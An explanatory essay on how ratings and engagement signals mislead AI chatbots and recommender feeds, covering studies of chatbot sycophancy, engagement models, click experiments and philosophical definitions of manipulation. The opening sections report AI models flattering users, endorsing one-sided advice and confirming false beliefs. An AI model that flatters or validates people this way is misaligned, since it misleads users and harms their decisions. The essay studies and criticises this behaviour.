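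We would expect this pattern if people like the advice when they get it and dislike it once they have acted on it. But the researchers did not compare earlier and later ratings from the same person. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and regret counted only if the user expressed it in that same conversation after coming back. The researchers also used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, so the selection partly explains the low ratings. Someone who sent the message and was glad of it would be less likely to be included. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

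Users who had adopted a false belief were an exception. They continued to rate their conversations above average, even when they appeared to have acted on the belief by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most expressed no regret, presumably because they still thought the belief was true.

### Have newer models improved?

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025, so the rates of 51% and 47% do not describe the models of late 2026. When reporters asked about the results in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study of Claude that sycophancy had been declining from one model generation to the next but had not disappeared.

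In an October article, *Why do large language models agree with users*, Sandle (2026) still described the problem as a weakness of many of the most sophisticated models. There is some evidence of improvement, mostly the developers' own claims, but it doesn't establish how often the newest models flatter people.

Reducing flattery might not reduce disempowering conversations. In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Anthropic reports that sycophancy was falling across model generations. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have left people with fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that troubling conversations made up more of the sample. A chatbot can also take over someone's decisions without flattering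 her, by writing whatever she asks for.

### What better ratings can catch

Ratings still help catch whatever disappoints people immediately, such as a wrong answer they recognise, a broken program or an article that doesn't deliver what its headline promised. OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Developers can also soften the bias in immediate ratings by how they build the preference model. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select among the answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The model therefore did not show the strong preference for disempowering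 answers that raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not favour less disempowering ones either. The prompts were artificial and the program that judged whether answers were disempowering was unreliable, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

A later rating can catch more. Suppose a company asks people for their opinion immediately and again after a week (the percentages are invented):

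| What the person received | Approve at once | Approve after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Bait article about the swimming pool | 10% | 10% |
| Advice to confront her sister tonight | 80% | 35% |
| Advice to hear her sister's side first | 60% | 70% |
| Confirmation that the neighbours are spying on her | 85% | 85% |

The immediate rating is enough to rule out the bait, but it ranks the two pieces of advice about the sister in the wrong order. The later rating corrects this because the person now knows how the confrontation went. Neither rating reveals the false belief about the neighbours, just as the users who acted on false beliefs still approved of their conversations with Claude.

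If a company waits a week to ask for a rating, fewer people will answer, and those whom the advice hurt most may have stopped using the product. Events during that week can also affect the rating. If the sister is unreasonable, good advice may end in a quarrel and get a bad rating. The company would need many answers to average out such effects, and it would have to wait a week for each one.

Raters can sometimes be better informed without waiting. The approving replies in the experiments were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone who has heard only her own side may not notice the omission, but a rater who had also read the sister's account could mark the answer down immediately. OpenAI's expert testers are a modest example. They knew how the company wanted its model to behave, and some of them sensed a problem that had not shown up in users' ratings.

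The information has to be about the dispute itself, though, such as what the other person would have said, and not just about who wrote the advice. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower. But approval still made them feel more in the right and less willing to apologise, and these effects did not detectably differ between the groups.

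## Does a click show what a person wants?

A reader may keep clicking on headlines and then give the articles one star. A company then has to choose between her clicks and her ratings when deciding what to show her next. Her clicks indicate a *revealed preference*, which is inferred from what she does, and her ratings indicate a *stated preference*, which she reports when asked. Recommenders rely mostly on revealed preferences, and there is a serious case for doing so.

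### The case for trusting behaviour

One view is that clicks show what a reader wants because she makes them freely. She has to spend time on an article she opens, whereas she can tell a survey that she wants more science reporting without giving anything up. Someone who enjoys celebrity gossip may also not want to admit it in a survey. And a company that overrules her clicks has to substitute somebody else's idea of what is good for her. The economist Tom Cunningham discusses this view in *Ranking by engagement* (2023). A blog post, *What does focusing on engagement mean for the platforms*, quotes his remark that "hard-headed engineers" often consider it paternalistic to evaluate quality, and sides with the engineers.

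Users with engagement-ranked feeds also consistently return more over the long run than users with chronological ones, according to the Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement*, another version of Cunningham's essay. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) review experiments with similar results in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*. Facebook and Instagram users spent less time on the platforms when researchers gave them a chronological feed in 2020, and Kalra's random feed in India cut usage by 35%. If ranked feeds mostly showed people things they regretted, one might expect them to gradually stop using them.

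What people say they prefer may be wrong when it conflicts with what they do. In a survey covering 48 countries and regions, 77% of people had watched online news videos in the past week, yet a majority said they would rather read the news. Capozza and colleagues suspect that platforms push video on people who don't prefer it. A defender of revealed preference could reply that people like video more than they admit. These two figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

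But actions can also conflict with each other. Capozza and colleagues describe a study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer of readers who ran into a newspaper's paywall at roughly random times. Readers were very willing to pay for news about subjects such as local politics and public health, and engagement data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. Paying and clicking are both actions, so the rule that actions count for more than words doesn't settle which to follow.

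### A model of a divided user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how users' actions can mislead even a company that only wants to please them. It compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

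In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as videos, and two parts of her make the decisions. If a video appeals to the impulsive part, "system 1", she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective part, "system 2", decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows what usually happens there. The outcome depends on four quantities:

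- *p*, the pull of the content, which the researchers call "moreishness": the probability that a video draws her straight on to the next
- *q*, the "span": the probability, after each video, that she still gets something out of watching more
- *v*, the average value of a video to her reflective self while that lasts
- *W*, the value of what she would otherwise do with the time

A visit has two phases. In the first, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each leaves her better off by v − W. Then she has had enough, but impulse may keep her there for another p/(1 − p) videos, each of which costs her W. So on average

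videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose two women each watch eight videos per visit, and each woman gains 2 from a video that is worth her time and loses 1 on a video that isn't (all the numbers here are invented). All eight videos are worth the first woman's time, so she gains 8 × 2 = 16. The second woman gets something out of four videos and then watches four more that she would rather have skipped, so she gains 4 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 4. A company that records only the length of visits can't tell that the first woman gained more.

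The next table shows what happens to the second woman as the company changes the pull of its videos and nothing else.

| Pull (p) | Videos per visit | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.889 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company's engagement would triple and then suddenly disappear, a drop that Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey". They prove that when only the pull varies, the level of pull that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if she had never visited.

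Pull can also come with value, as in a comedy clip that is hard to stop watching because it is funny. If v were 3 + p in the example, the woman's net benefit would rise from 8 with no pull to 9 at a pull of 0.5, then fall to 7.2 at 0.8. As long as her net benefit was rising with pull, the company would be right to treat longer visits as a good sign.

Engagement can also mislead when the user isn't acting on impulse. A learner might need two excellent videos to fix a tap, each worth 5 to her, or five mediocre ones worth 2 each. If W is 1, the short course gains her 8 and the long one 5, but the long one gets more than twice the engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must have either more pull than the best content or a longer span and a lower value. Trusting behaviour is therefore sound on sites where nothing has much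 pull and everything is about equally valuable, because maximising engagement there comes close to maximising the user's benefit.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people choose the best option on offer. Optimising for engagement can still leave them much worse off, because engagement is a crude measure of benefit. For example, a sitcom that someone half enjoys and a documentary they remember for years may each count as one view.

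In the two-part model, opening the app is better evidence of what the user wants than staying on it, because her reflective self decides whether to open it. But opening it only shows that she expects the visit to be worth at least as much as the alternative. The woman with a pull of 0.8 keeps coming back, even though she gets half the benefit she would get from videos with no pull. High retention therefore doesn't show that a feed serves people as well as it could.

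Other observations could help separate value from pull. If visits become longer while fewer people come, pull is a likely cause. A reminder to take a break should have little effect on users who still want to watch, but it gives those watching on impulse a chance to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if pull is more persistent than interest (p greater than q), people benefit least from the longest visits, which a survey after each visit could detect.

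The model shows that long visits can be bad for people, but not how often they are. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a choice of perspective, not a finding. It also assumes that the person correctly predicts how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates the app's pull, or opens it out of habit, could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

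A user who knows that the system learns from her may also act against her immediate wishes. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of somebody who wants calm music while she works, although other music would keep her listening longer. If the other music would hold her for ten songs and calm music for five, she has to accept the other music less than half the time it comes up to make calm music the better choice for the system. Few listeners would work this out, and the log of one who did would reflect her strategy as well as her tastes.

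### The same article in a different place

If a click depended only on how much a reader wanted an article, the article's position in a list would not affect whether it was clicked. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, tested this with 370 Americans. Each participant chose one article from a list of ten on each of four political topics, for 1,480 choices in total. Each topic's ten articles covered the same event but came from different news outlets. The researchers put the articles in random order and also showed 204 of the participants randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares.

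They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which every article has a score U and the probability of choosing it is e^U divided by the sum of e^U for all ten articles:

U = political fit + β × (10 − position) + γ × ln(likes)

β measures how much position matters, and γ measures how much likes matter. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 likes to 100 helps an article as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

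In the fitted model, moving an article from the bottom to the top makes a click about two and a half times as likely (an increase of 141–162%). Giving it the highest displayed counts instead of the lowest makes a click roughly three times as likely (an increase of 158–268%). The raw clicks show a similar pattern. Articles at the top got 17.8% of clicks and those at the bottom 7.8%, while articles with the most likes got 21% and those with the fewest 7.2%. The displayed counts also predicted clicks better than the match between the reader's politics and the article's.

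The order and the counts were random, so they caused these differences. A defender of revealed preference could reply that it is reasonable to follow likes because a high count is usually a sign of quality. In this experiment the counts had no connection to quality, but the participants couldn't know that. They also had to pick one report of an event, and may have had little reason to prefer it to another. People with a strong preference, or with the option of reading nothing, might be harder to sway.

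A recommender that treats clicks as a direct measure of preference will still make mistakes. If it puts one of two equally appealing articles at the top and the other at the bottom, it may record more than twice as many clicks for the first and score it as more appealing. Its next ranking would repeat the error. A company can correct for this by shuffling some lists, as the researchers did.

### Better understanding or better exploitation?

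A new ranking may get more clicks because it better matches what people like, or because it takes more advantage of their limited attention and reasoning. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tried to separate these explanations with simulated users. They first showed each user every item on its own and treated the items that user was most likely to click as favourites. They then showed each user ranked lists and measured the click-through rate and the share of clicks that went to favourites.

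One simulation used a model of clicking behaviour trained on records from a search engine, with 35,000 queries. The researchers compared two extreme rankings. In the first, items were ordered by how likely the user was to click each one if it were shown alone. The second was the order with the most expected clicks, which the researchers found by trying every possible order.

| Ranking | Click-through rate | Share of clicks on favourites |
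|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% |
| By most expected clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% |

Per 1,000 showings, clicks therefore rose from about 196 to 232, but clicks on favourites fell from roughly 165 to 130. Clicks on items the users had liked less rose from about 31 to 102, which accounts for the whole increase. Three ordinary learning systems, trained on an equal mixture of records from the two rankings, fell in between, with click-through rates of about 20% and 72–75% of clicks on favourites.

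A smaller simulation shows how the order of a list can do this. Users choose between a fast but expensive way to travel, which is their favourite, and a slow but cheap one. The list also includes a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the cheap option. Placing the cheap option and the decoy together at the top makes the cheap option look good by comparison. The click-through rate rises slightly, from 25.6% to 26.4%, while the favourite's share of clicks falls from 50% to 24%, partly because it has moved down the list.

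These results come from simulated people, so they show that the two explanations can be distinguished, but not how much of any real company's growth comes from exploitation. Clickbait may also count as a favourite because, as in Everitt and colleagues' redesign, a headline shown on its own still provokes curiosity. Zhu and colleagues' method can therefore detect exploitation through the arrangement of a list, but not through the items themselves.

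### People who want quality and click on something else

People often click on trivial stories but still have a clear sense of what matters, according to research by Kim Christian Schrøder that Nieman Lab reported. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared people's instinctive reactions to posts with what they said they wanted to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They also divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not clearly react to them more. The researchers identified these sources mainly with reliability ratings from the company NewsGuard. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy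 post had brought a flood of similar ones.

The study can't show how common this gap is. Its final sample was 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, and the researchers excluded people without a gap because they wanted to interview those who had one. The timer and the instructions also encouraged impulsive reactions, and the coins had no value outside the study.

In the interviews, participants designed a feed for an invented person, such as an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds resembled a popularity ranking even less than random feeds did, and most participants found them more satisfying. But people may choose things for others that they would skip themselves. Kim and colleagues describe the task as judging what ought to be visible in a shared space, which is different from saying what one would enjoy.

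### How reliable are the things people say?

The preferences people state can be ones they only aspire to. Capozza and colleagues cite an experiment in which viewers chose opinion programmes over straight news even when researchers offered them meaningful rewards for learning facts. Another study they describe estimated that readers value having their beliefs confirmed about as much as they value accuracy. Someone who says in a survey that she wants accurate news may be sincere but leave out that she also wants her beliefs confirmed.

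People can also lack the knowledge to get what they say they want. Two of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to build a trustworthy feed but ended up with something like an engagement ranking, because they didn't know which outlets were reliable. In a larger study that Capozza and colleagues summarise, about half of Americans were unsure which of two versions of a major political story was true. This ignorance also makes clicks misleading. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* reports three studies in which people strongly preferred to click on and share news they believed was accurate. It also uses a model to show how producers of misinformation can still get inattentive readers to engage more with false stories. A person may therefore click on a false story because they want true news.

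Preferences also change. One of Kim and colleagues' participants pointed out that people may feel liberal on some days and not on others. Another said that many people have no strong preference at all. When people have no strong preference, a survey may record an opinion they formed only because somebody asked.

Yet what people say they will like can be informative. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films. In 2023 and 2024, the site asked members to predict their ratings of particular films that they said they hadn't seen. The researchers found 551 cases in which the member rated the film at least a day later, and compared the accuracy of the members' predictions with that of several recommender systems.

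| Who predicted the rating | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Best recommender the researchers trained | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The members presumably knew things that their records didn't contain, such as that a trailer hadn't interested them. Adding their guesses to all the data the recommenders had reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question.

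This is good evidence for asking people, but it has limits. Members ignored 98.8% of the questions, and only about 2% of their guesses led to a later rating that the researchers could use, mostly for films that the member had chosen to watch. In ranking one member's films, the members' lead over the trained recommenders was small enough to be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well or better. Chen and colleagues also review earlier psychological research that suggests people know themselves less well. In one experiment, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself.

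The wording of the question probably matters a great deal. A person who answers "How many stars will you give this film?" is making a forecast that she can later find to be wrong. If she is asked "Do you want more serious news?", her answer expresses the standards she endorses, and no single experience can refute it. The good results from MovieLens therefore don't show that people's general statements about what they want are accurate.

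### What can we learn about a single choice?

Take a woman who opens a story about a local politician's divorce, which is at the top of her feed. Different records would help to explain her choice in different ways:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Her click | She opened this story, in this position, with these alternatives | Whether she would have opened it lower down |
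| A long stay on the page | Something held her attention | Whether it was value or pull |
| Her return the next day | She probably expected the visit to be worthwhile | Whether this story had anything to do with it |
| Her forecast for this story | What she expected to get from it | Whether she was right |
| Her general wish for serious news | A standard that she endorses | Whether she wants an exception tonight |
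| Her opinion a week later | Whether she is glad she read it | What she would have thought of another story |

Her return is especially hard to link to the story. *Ranking by engagement* notes that nobody can directly observe how much one item contributes to long-run retention, so companies have to infer it from experiments.

Experiments have a similar limit when the question is about one person. In the news-selection study, the top position got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom position 7.8%. If being at the top never put anybody off, about 56% of the clicks on top articles (10 of every 17.8) would not have happened had those articles been at the bottom. But the experiment can't show whether this woman's click was one of them. Even if it was, the click may not have been a mistake, since she might be glad she noticed the story.

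Several records of the same choice, such as a reader's forecast, her click and her later judgment, can help show why she clicked. If she predicts that she won't like the story, opens it anyway and regrets it a week later, the story's pull explains the click much better than its value to her. If she expects little but is glad she read it, her click was a better guide to its value than her forecast.

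## When does exploiting an impulse count as manipulation?

A feed exploits an impulse when a reader clicks on a story more because of its pull than because of its value to her. That alone doesn't make the feed manipulative, since a comedy clip also exploits an impulse. Philosophers have proposed several tests for manipulation, but none is generally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Under one test, a company would have to fix its misleading headlines, while under another, almost everything it ranks by engagement would count as manipulation.

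### Four cases

Four invented cases show the differences. In two of them, a reader sees the headline "You won't believe what this town found under its swimming pool" and clicks out of curiosity. In the mosaic case, the article describes a Roman mosaic and she enjoys it, while in the water-pipe case it describes an old pipe and she feels cheated.

In the taunt case, the feed shows her the stranger's post about library users because she tends to reply to such posts when she is angry. She replies, but would rather not have seen the post. In the documentary case, she plans to go to bed, but the app offers her a film about octopuses at an hour when she is usually too tired to resist. She watches to the end, and a week later she is glad she did.

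Assume for now that a human editor picks each item, knowing what reaction it will get.

### Five tests

A common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers only influences that produce behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That leaves out familiar tactics such as guilt trips, as well as all four cases, because the reader sees each item and could scroll past it. A looser reading covers any influence that works by something other than reasons. It includes all four cases, but also graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anybody would call manipulative.

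The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a narrower test in 1996. On his view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something that matters little to the choice at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups this view with other accounts of manipulation as trickery.

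By Noggle's test, the water-pipe headline is manipulative because it wrongly leads the reader to expect something amazing. The mosaic headline creates the same expectation, but correctly. The taunt is harder to classify. The reader's anger may suit the situation, since the stranger has insulted people who did nothing wrong. The fault, if there is one, is in her attention, which the editor has drawn to a quarrel that doesn't matter to her. The documentary is not manipulative, because she has no false beliefs about it and the film is as good as it looks.

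Noggle's 2025 version, the "Mistake Account", also covers people who knowingly act against their better judgement. He added this to explain nagging and peer pressure, which can work without tricking anyone. Under this version, the documentary would count as manipulation if the reader pressed play while thinking she ought to be asleep.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. One of the paper's examples is a psychiatrist whose advertisements target people suspected of having depression and appear at the times of day when those people probably feel worst.

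The mosaic headline teases readers openly, since anyone can see that it withholds something. The water-pipe headline deceives them by hiding that the article won't deliver what the headline promises, and Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of covert influence. In the other two cases, the reader sees the item but doesn't know that the editor chose the taunt because of her temper or the film because of her tiredness, so both resemble the psychiatrist's advertisements.

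The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He included "sufficiently" because otherwise a friend who described an option in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. How much reflection is enough depends on the decision. A click that takes ten seconds of someone's time presumably needs very little, while giving up an hour of sleep needs more.

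Sunstein has since put more emphasis on trickery in his definition. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he described manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. By that definition, the water-pipe case is more clearly manipulation and the documentary less clearly so, since nobody has lied to the viewer about the film.

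Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks at how the influencer chose the method. Somebody acts manipulatively, on his account, if two things are true:

- he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so

Klenk first called this carelessness, but later renamed it indifference because a manipulator may plan with great care. The manipulator is indifferent in the sense that he would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to his target.

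An editor who picks items only for the reaction they get is indifferent in all four cases, including the mosaic. He would also be indifferent if he had tested a plain, informative headline against the vague one and kept the plain one because it won more clicks. Klenk accepts this kind of result. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because they win votes, and Klenk counts the politician as manipulative. He also accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative on his account, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong.

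| Test | Mosaic | Water pipe | Taunt | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason (strict) | No | No | No | No |
| Bypasses reason (loose) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | No | Yes | Probably | If she thought she should sleep |
| Covert exploitation (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2015) | Probably not | To some degree | Yes | To some degree |
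| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply the definitions to invented cases, and supporters of each account might dispute some of them.

The two headlines are identical, and so is the reader's curiosity when she clicks. Tests based on whether she was misled can distinguish them, because that depends on the article. Klenk's test gives the same result for both, because the editor chose them for the same reason.

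The accounts differ on the documentary because the only objection is to its timing, which took advantage of her tiredness. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms the process of deciding, so a good outcome doesn't remove the harm. On Noggle's 1996 account, a process isn't manipulative if it leaves no faulty belief, desire or emotion behind.

Klenk's test seems most useful for judging an objective, and the trickery test for judging an item. A designer can use Klenk's test to see what is wrong with ranking by replies, which is that the score contains nothing about the reader's reasons. But the test alone gives her no reason to remove the water-pipe article before the mosaic one.

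### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In their 2023 paper on manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues proposed asking four separate questions instead of choosing one definition. Does the system have an incentive to influence people? Does it intend to? Are people unaware of the influence? Does it harm them?

A system trained on immediate reactions has an incentive in all four cases, but the harm varies. Under one definition the paper discusses, an action harms somebody if she would on balance have been better off without it. By that definition, the taunt harms the reader, the water-pipe article harms her slightly, and the other two items don't harm her.

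That verdict depends on what she would have seen instead. If the next post in line was a worse insult, the taunt may have left her better off. Carroll and colleagues list several possible comparisons, including random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed and no platform at all. They also point out that people disagree politically about which changes in belief are harmful.

A definition of manipulation has problems whether it omits any of the four questions or includes them all. One that required an incentive, covertness and harm but not intent would cover a system that did something harmful once, by chance, while trying random options. Requiring intent would exclude that accident, but there is no agreed way to measure intent in software.

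### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Real feeds have no editor who picks each item. Sunstein (2015) insists that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, and Susser and colleagues also include intention in their definition. If they are right, a ranking system that only sorts posts by predicted replies may be unable to manipulate anyone.

Whether the feed has intentions depends partly on which result we ask about. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Hal Ashton, based on criminal law, in which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By this definition, the feed arguably intends the reply to the taunt, because it could have shown other posts, it records replies, it predicts how likely the taunt is to get one, and a reply raises its score. But it doesn't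 intend the anger that makes people call the taunt manipulative, because it doesn't observe anger and may have no representation of it.

The people who run the feed do have intentions, though they may never have wanted to make anybody angry. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get somebody to do something and be reckless about how. This fits a company that rewards replies and knows that many of them are angry. Nikita Bier has said X knew that angry replies were leading people to see more ragebait. A company that knew this and did nothing would be reckless. X says it changed the ranking, so whether it was reckless depends on how long it had known and whether the change was enough.

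A company that has never checked whether its feed exploits impulses is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calling an algorithm manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Without such a standard, a company could avoid the charge by not studying its own feed. Other philosophers say software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like".

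In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that a system's function can make its influence manipulative, even if no person or machine intended the result. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and how it selects a video doesn't depend on whether the video gives the viewer a reason to watch. Klenk says this makes the feature's influence manipulative, but he acknowledges that his view needs refining so that it doesn't condemn too many AI systems.

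It makes little difference to the reader which of these views is correct, because she sees the same post either way. The answer matters mainly for assigning blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that discussing a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility, and the designers, unlike the system, can be held to account.

### Does knowing that feeds provoke us help?

Many people now know that feeds favour provocative posts. If manipulation must be covert, their knowledge might seem to turn it into something else.

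Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm shows her emotionally charged posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still resents the media and the left more after browsing. Klenk considers her manipulated, although nothing about the influence is hidden from her. He adds that if being aware of an influence stopped it from being manipulation, victims who could have spotted a trick would be partly to blame for it, and governments could try to solve the problem by educating users instead of restraining companies.

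Susser and colleagues have a partial answer. They write that the *attempt* to hide an influence is central to manipulation, and that the target's ignorance determines only whether the attempt succeeds. A company that conceals how it picks posts could therefore be acting manipulatively even towards someone who works out what it is doing. Susser and colleagues also argue that telling people they are targets isn't enough to neutralise the influence. People would have to know who is behind it, what strategy that person is using and why.

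Marianne knows about feeds in general, but she probably can't tell which of tonight's posts are there because she replied to something similar last week. She could tell if those posts were labeled "You are seeing this because you often reply to posts that annoy you." The label would make the influence much less hidden, but it wouldn't necessarily stop her from getting angry. Sunstein similarly argues that subliminal advertising would not become acceptable just because a cinema announced it.

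Carroll and colleagues instead say that somebody who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and that somebody who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced. Neither word fits Marianne well, because she doesn't welcome the resentment but still has other options, including closing the app. Her case is a good reason not to require that manipulation be completely covert. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also hold that people can be manipulated while knowing about the influence and how it works.

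### Regret afterwards, and approval afterwards

The reader regrets seeing the taunt and is glad she watched the documentary. Her later opinion doesn't settle whether either one manipulated her, because regret has many causes. Someone may regret watching a dull film whose trailer was honest, or reading accurate news about a friend's illness. Sunstein's sign of manipulation is a *justified* sense of betrayal, in which the person can fairly complain that she had no real chance to decide for herself. The water-pipe headline gives the reader grounds for that complaint, unlike the dull film with the honest trailer.

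Later approval is an equally poor test of manipulation. Sunstein points out that a salesman may manipulate someone into buying a car that she later enjoys very much. Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation harms people, because it leaves them unable to understand why they acted as they did. They accept that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify that harm.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition, by contrast, covers only influences that typically go against the person's interests, or probably do so in the particular situation. Her definition might exclude the documentary, depending on whether we judge the film itself or the practice of keeping tired people awake.

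We can partly resolve this by asking the viewer whether the film was worth her time and whether she accepts the way the app influenced her to watch it. She may be glad she saw the film and still object when she learns that the app offered it because she rarely stops watching at that hour.

The second answer resembles what Ashton and Franklin call a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. In their terms, a woman who enjoys online quarrels but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure. Another woman may enjoy them without regret. The two might reply to the same taunts equally often, but only the first would object to a feed that encourages the habit. Meta-preferences aren't perfect evidence either, because a system could change them too. After a year of angry arguments, someone may come to see her temper as a virtue.

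Consent in advance is a stronger defence than approval afterwards. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Similarly, if a viewer asked an app to tempt her into watching more documentaries, the app would be carrying out a plan she made when she was calm. But the viewer in the documentary case made no such request, and opening an app is weak evidence of consent to every technique it might use.

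### Is every emotional appeal suspect?

Most moral arguments appeal to emotion, and that alone doesn't make them manipulative. It is perfectly reasonable, for example, to ask a child how he would feel if somebody took his toy. Under Noggle's 1996 test, appealing to an emotion is manipulative only if the emotion doesn't suit the situation. Anger at a hospital that hid its infection figures is appropriate, so the nurse who revealed them did not manipulate her readers by making them angry.

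Sunstein would look at whether people still understand and weigh the facts. He discusses graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which are designed to provoke a strong reaction. If tests showed that people understood the risks better after seeing the warnings, he would have a good argument that the warnings are not manipulative. He also thinks that saving lives could justify some manipulative warnings.

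Some reactions don't need any deliberation. Barnhill (2016) questioned Sunstein's definition in a commentary. Klenk cites her and objects that many influences aren't manipulative even though they aren't meant to engage reflection. A comedian, for example, isn't trying to make the audience deliberate before they laugh. Sunstein acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote about immediate attraction to food or people.

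Feeds complicate the question because the person who writes a post and the company that promotes it may have different reasons. Sunstein's *Manipulation* opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts themselves, and the same held for negative posts. The users' friends presumably meant what they wrote, but Facebook influenced the users by choosing which of those posts to leave out.

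The nurse's post can therefore be an honest appeal even if promoting it was manipulative. On Klenk's account, it was manipulative if the feed promoted the post only to get replies. That doesn't mean the feed should hide the post.

### Where the law draws the line

Sunstein argued in 2015 that manipulation has too many shades for a general ban, which would be vague and cover too much ordinary speech. In the United States, such a ban would also face severe obstacles under the First Amendment. He saw more room for narrow rules, for example on credit cards and mortgages.

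The European Union has written two bans that could apply to feeds, with different thresholds. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
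- As a result, somebody makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

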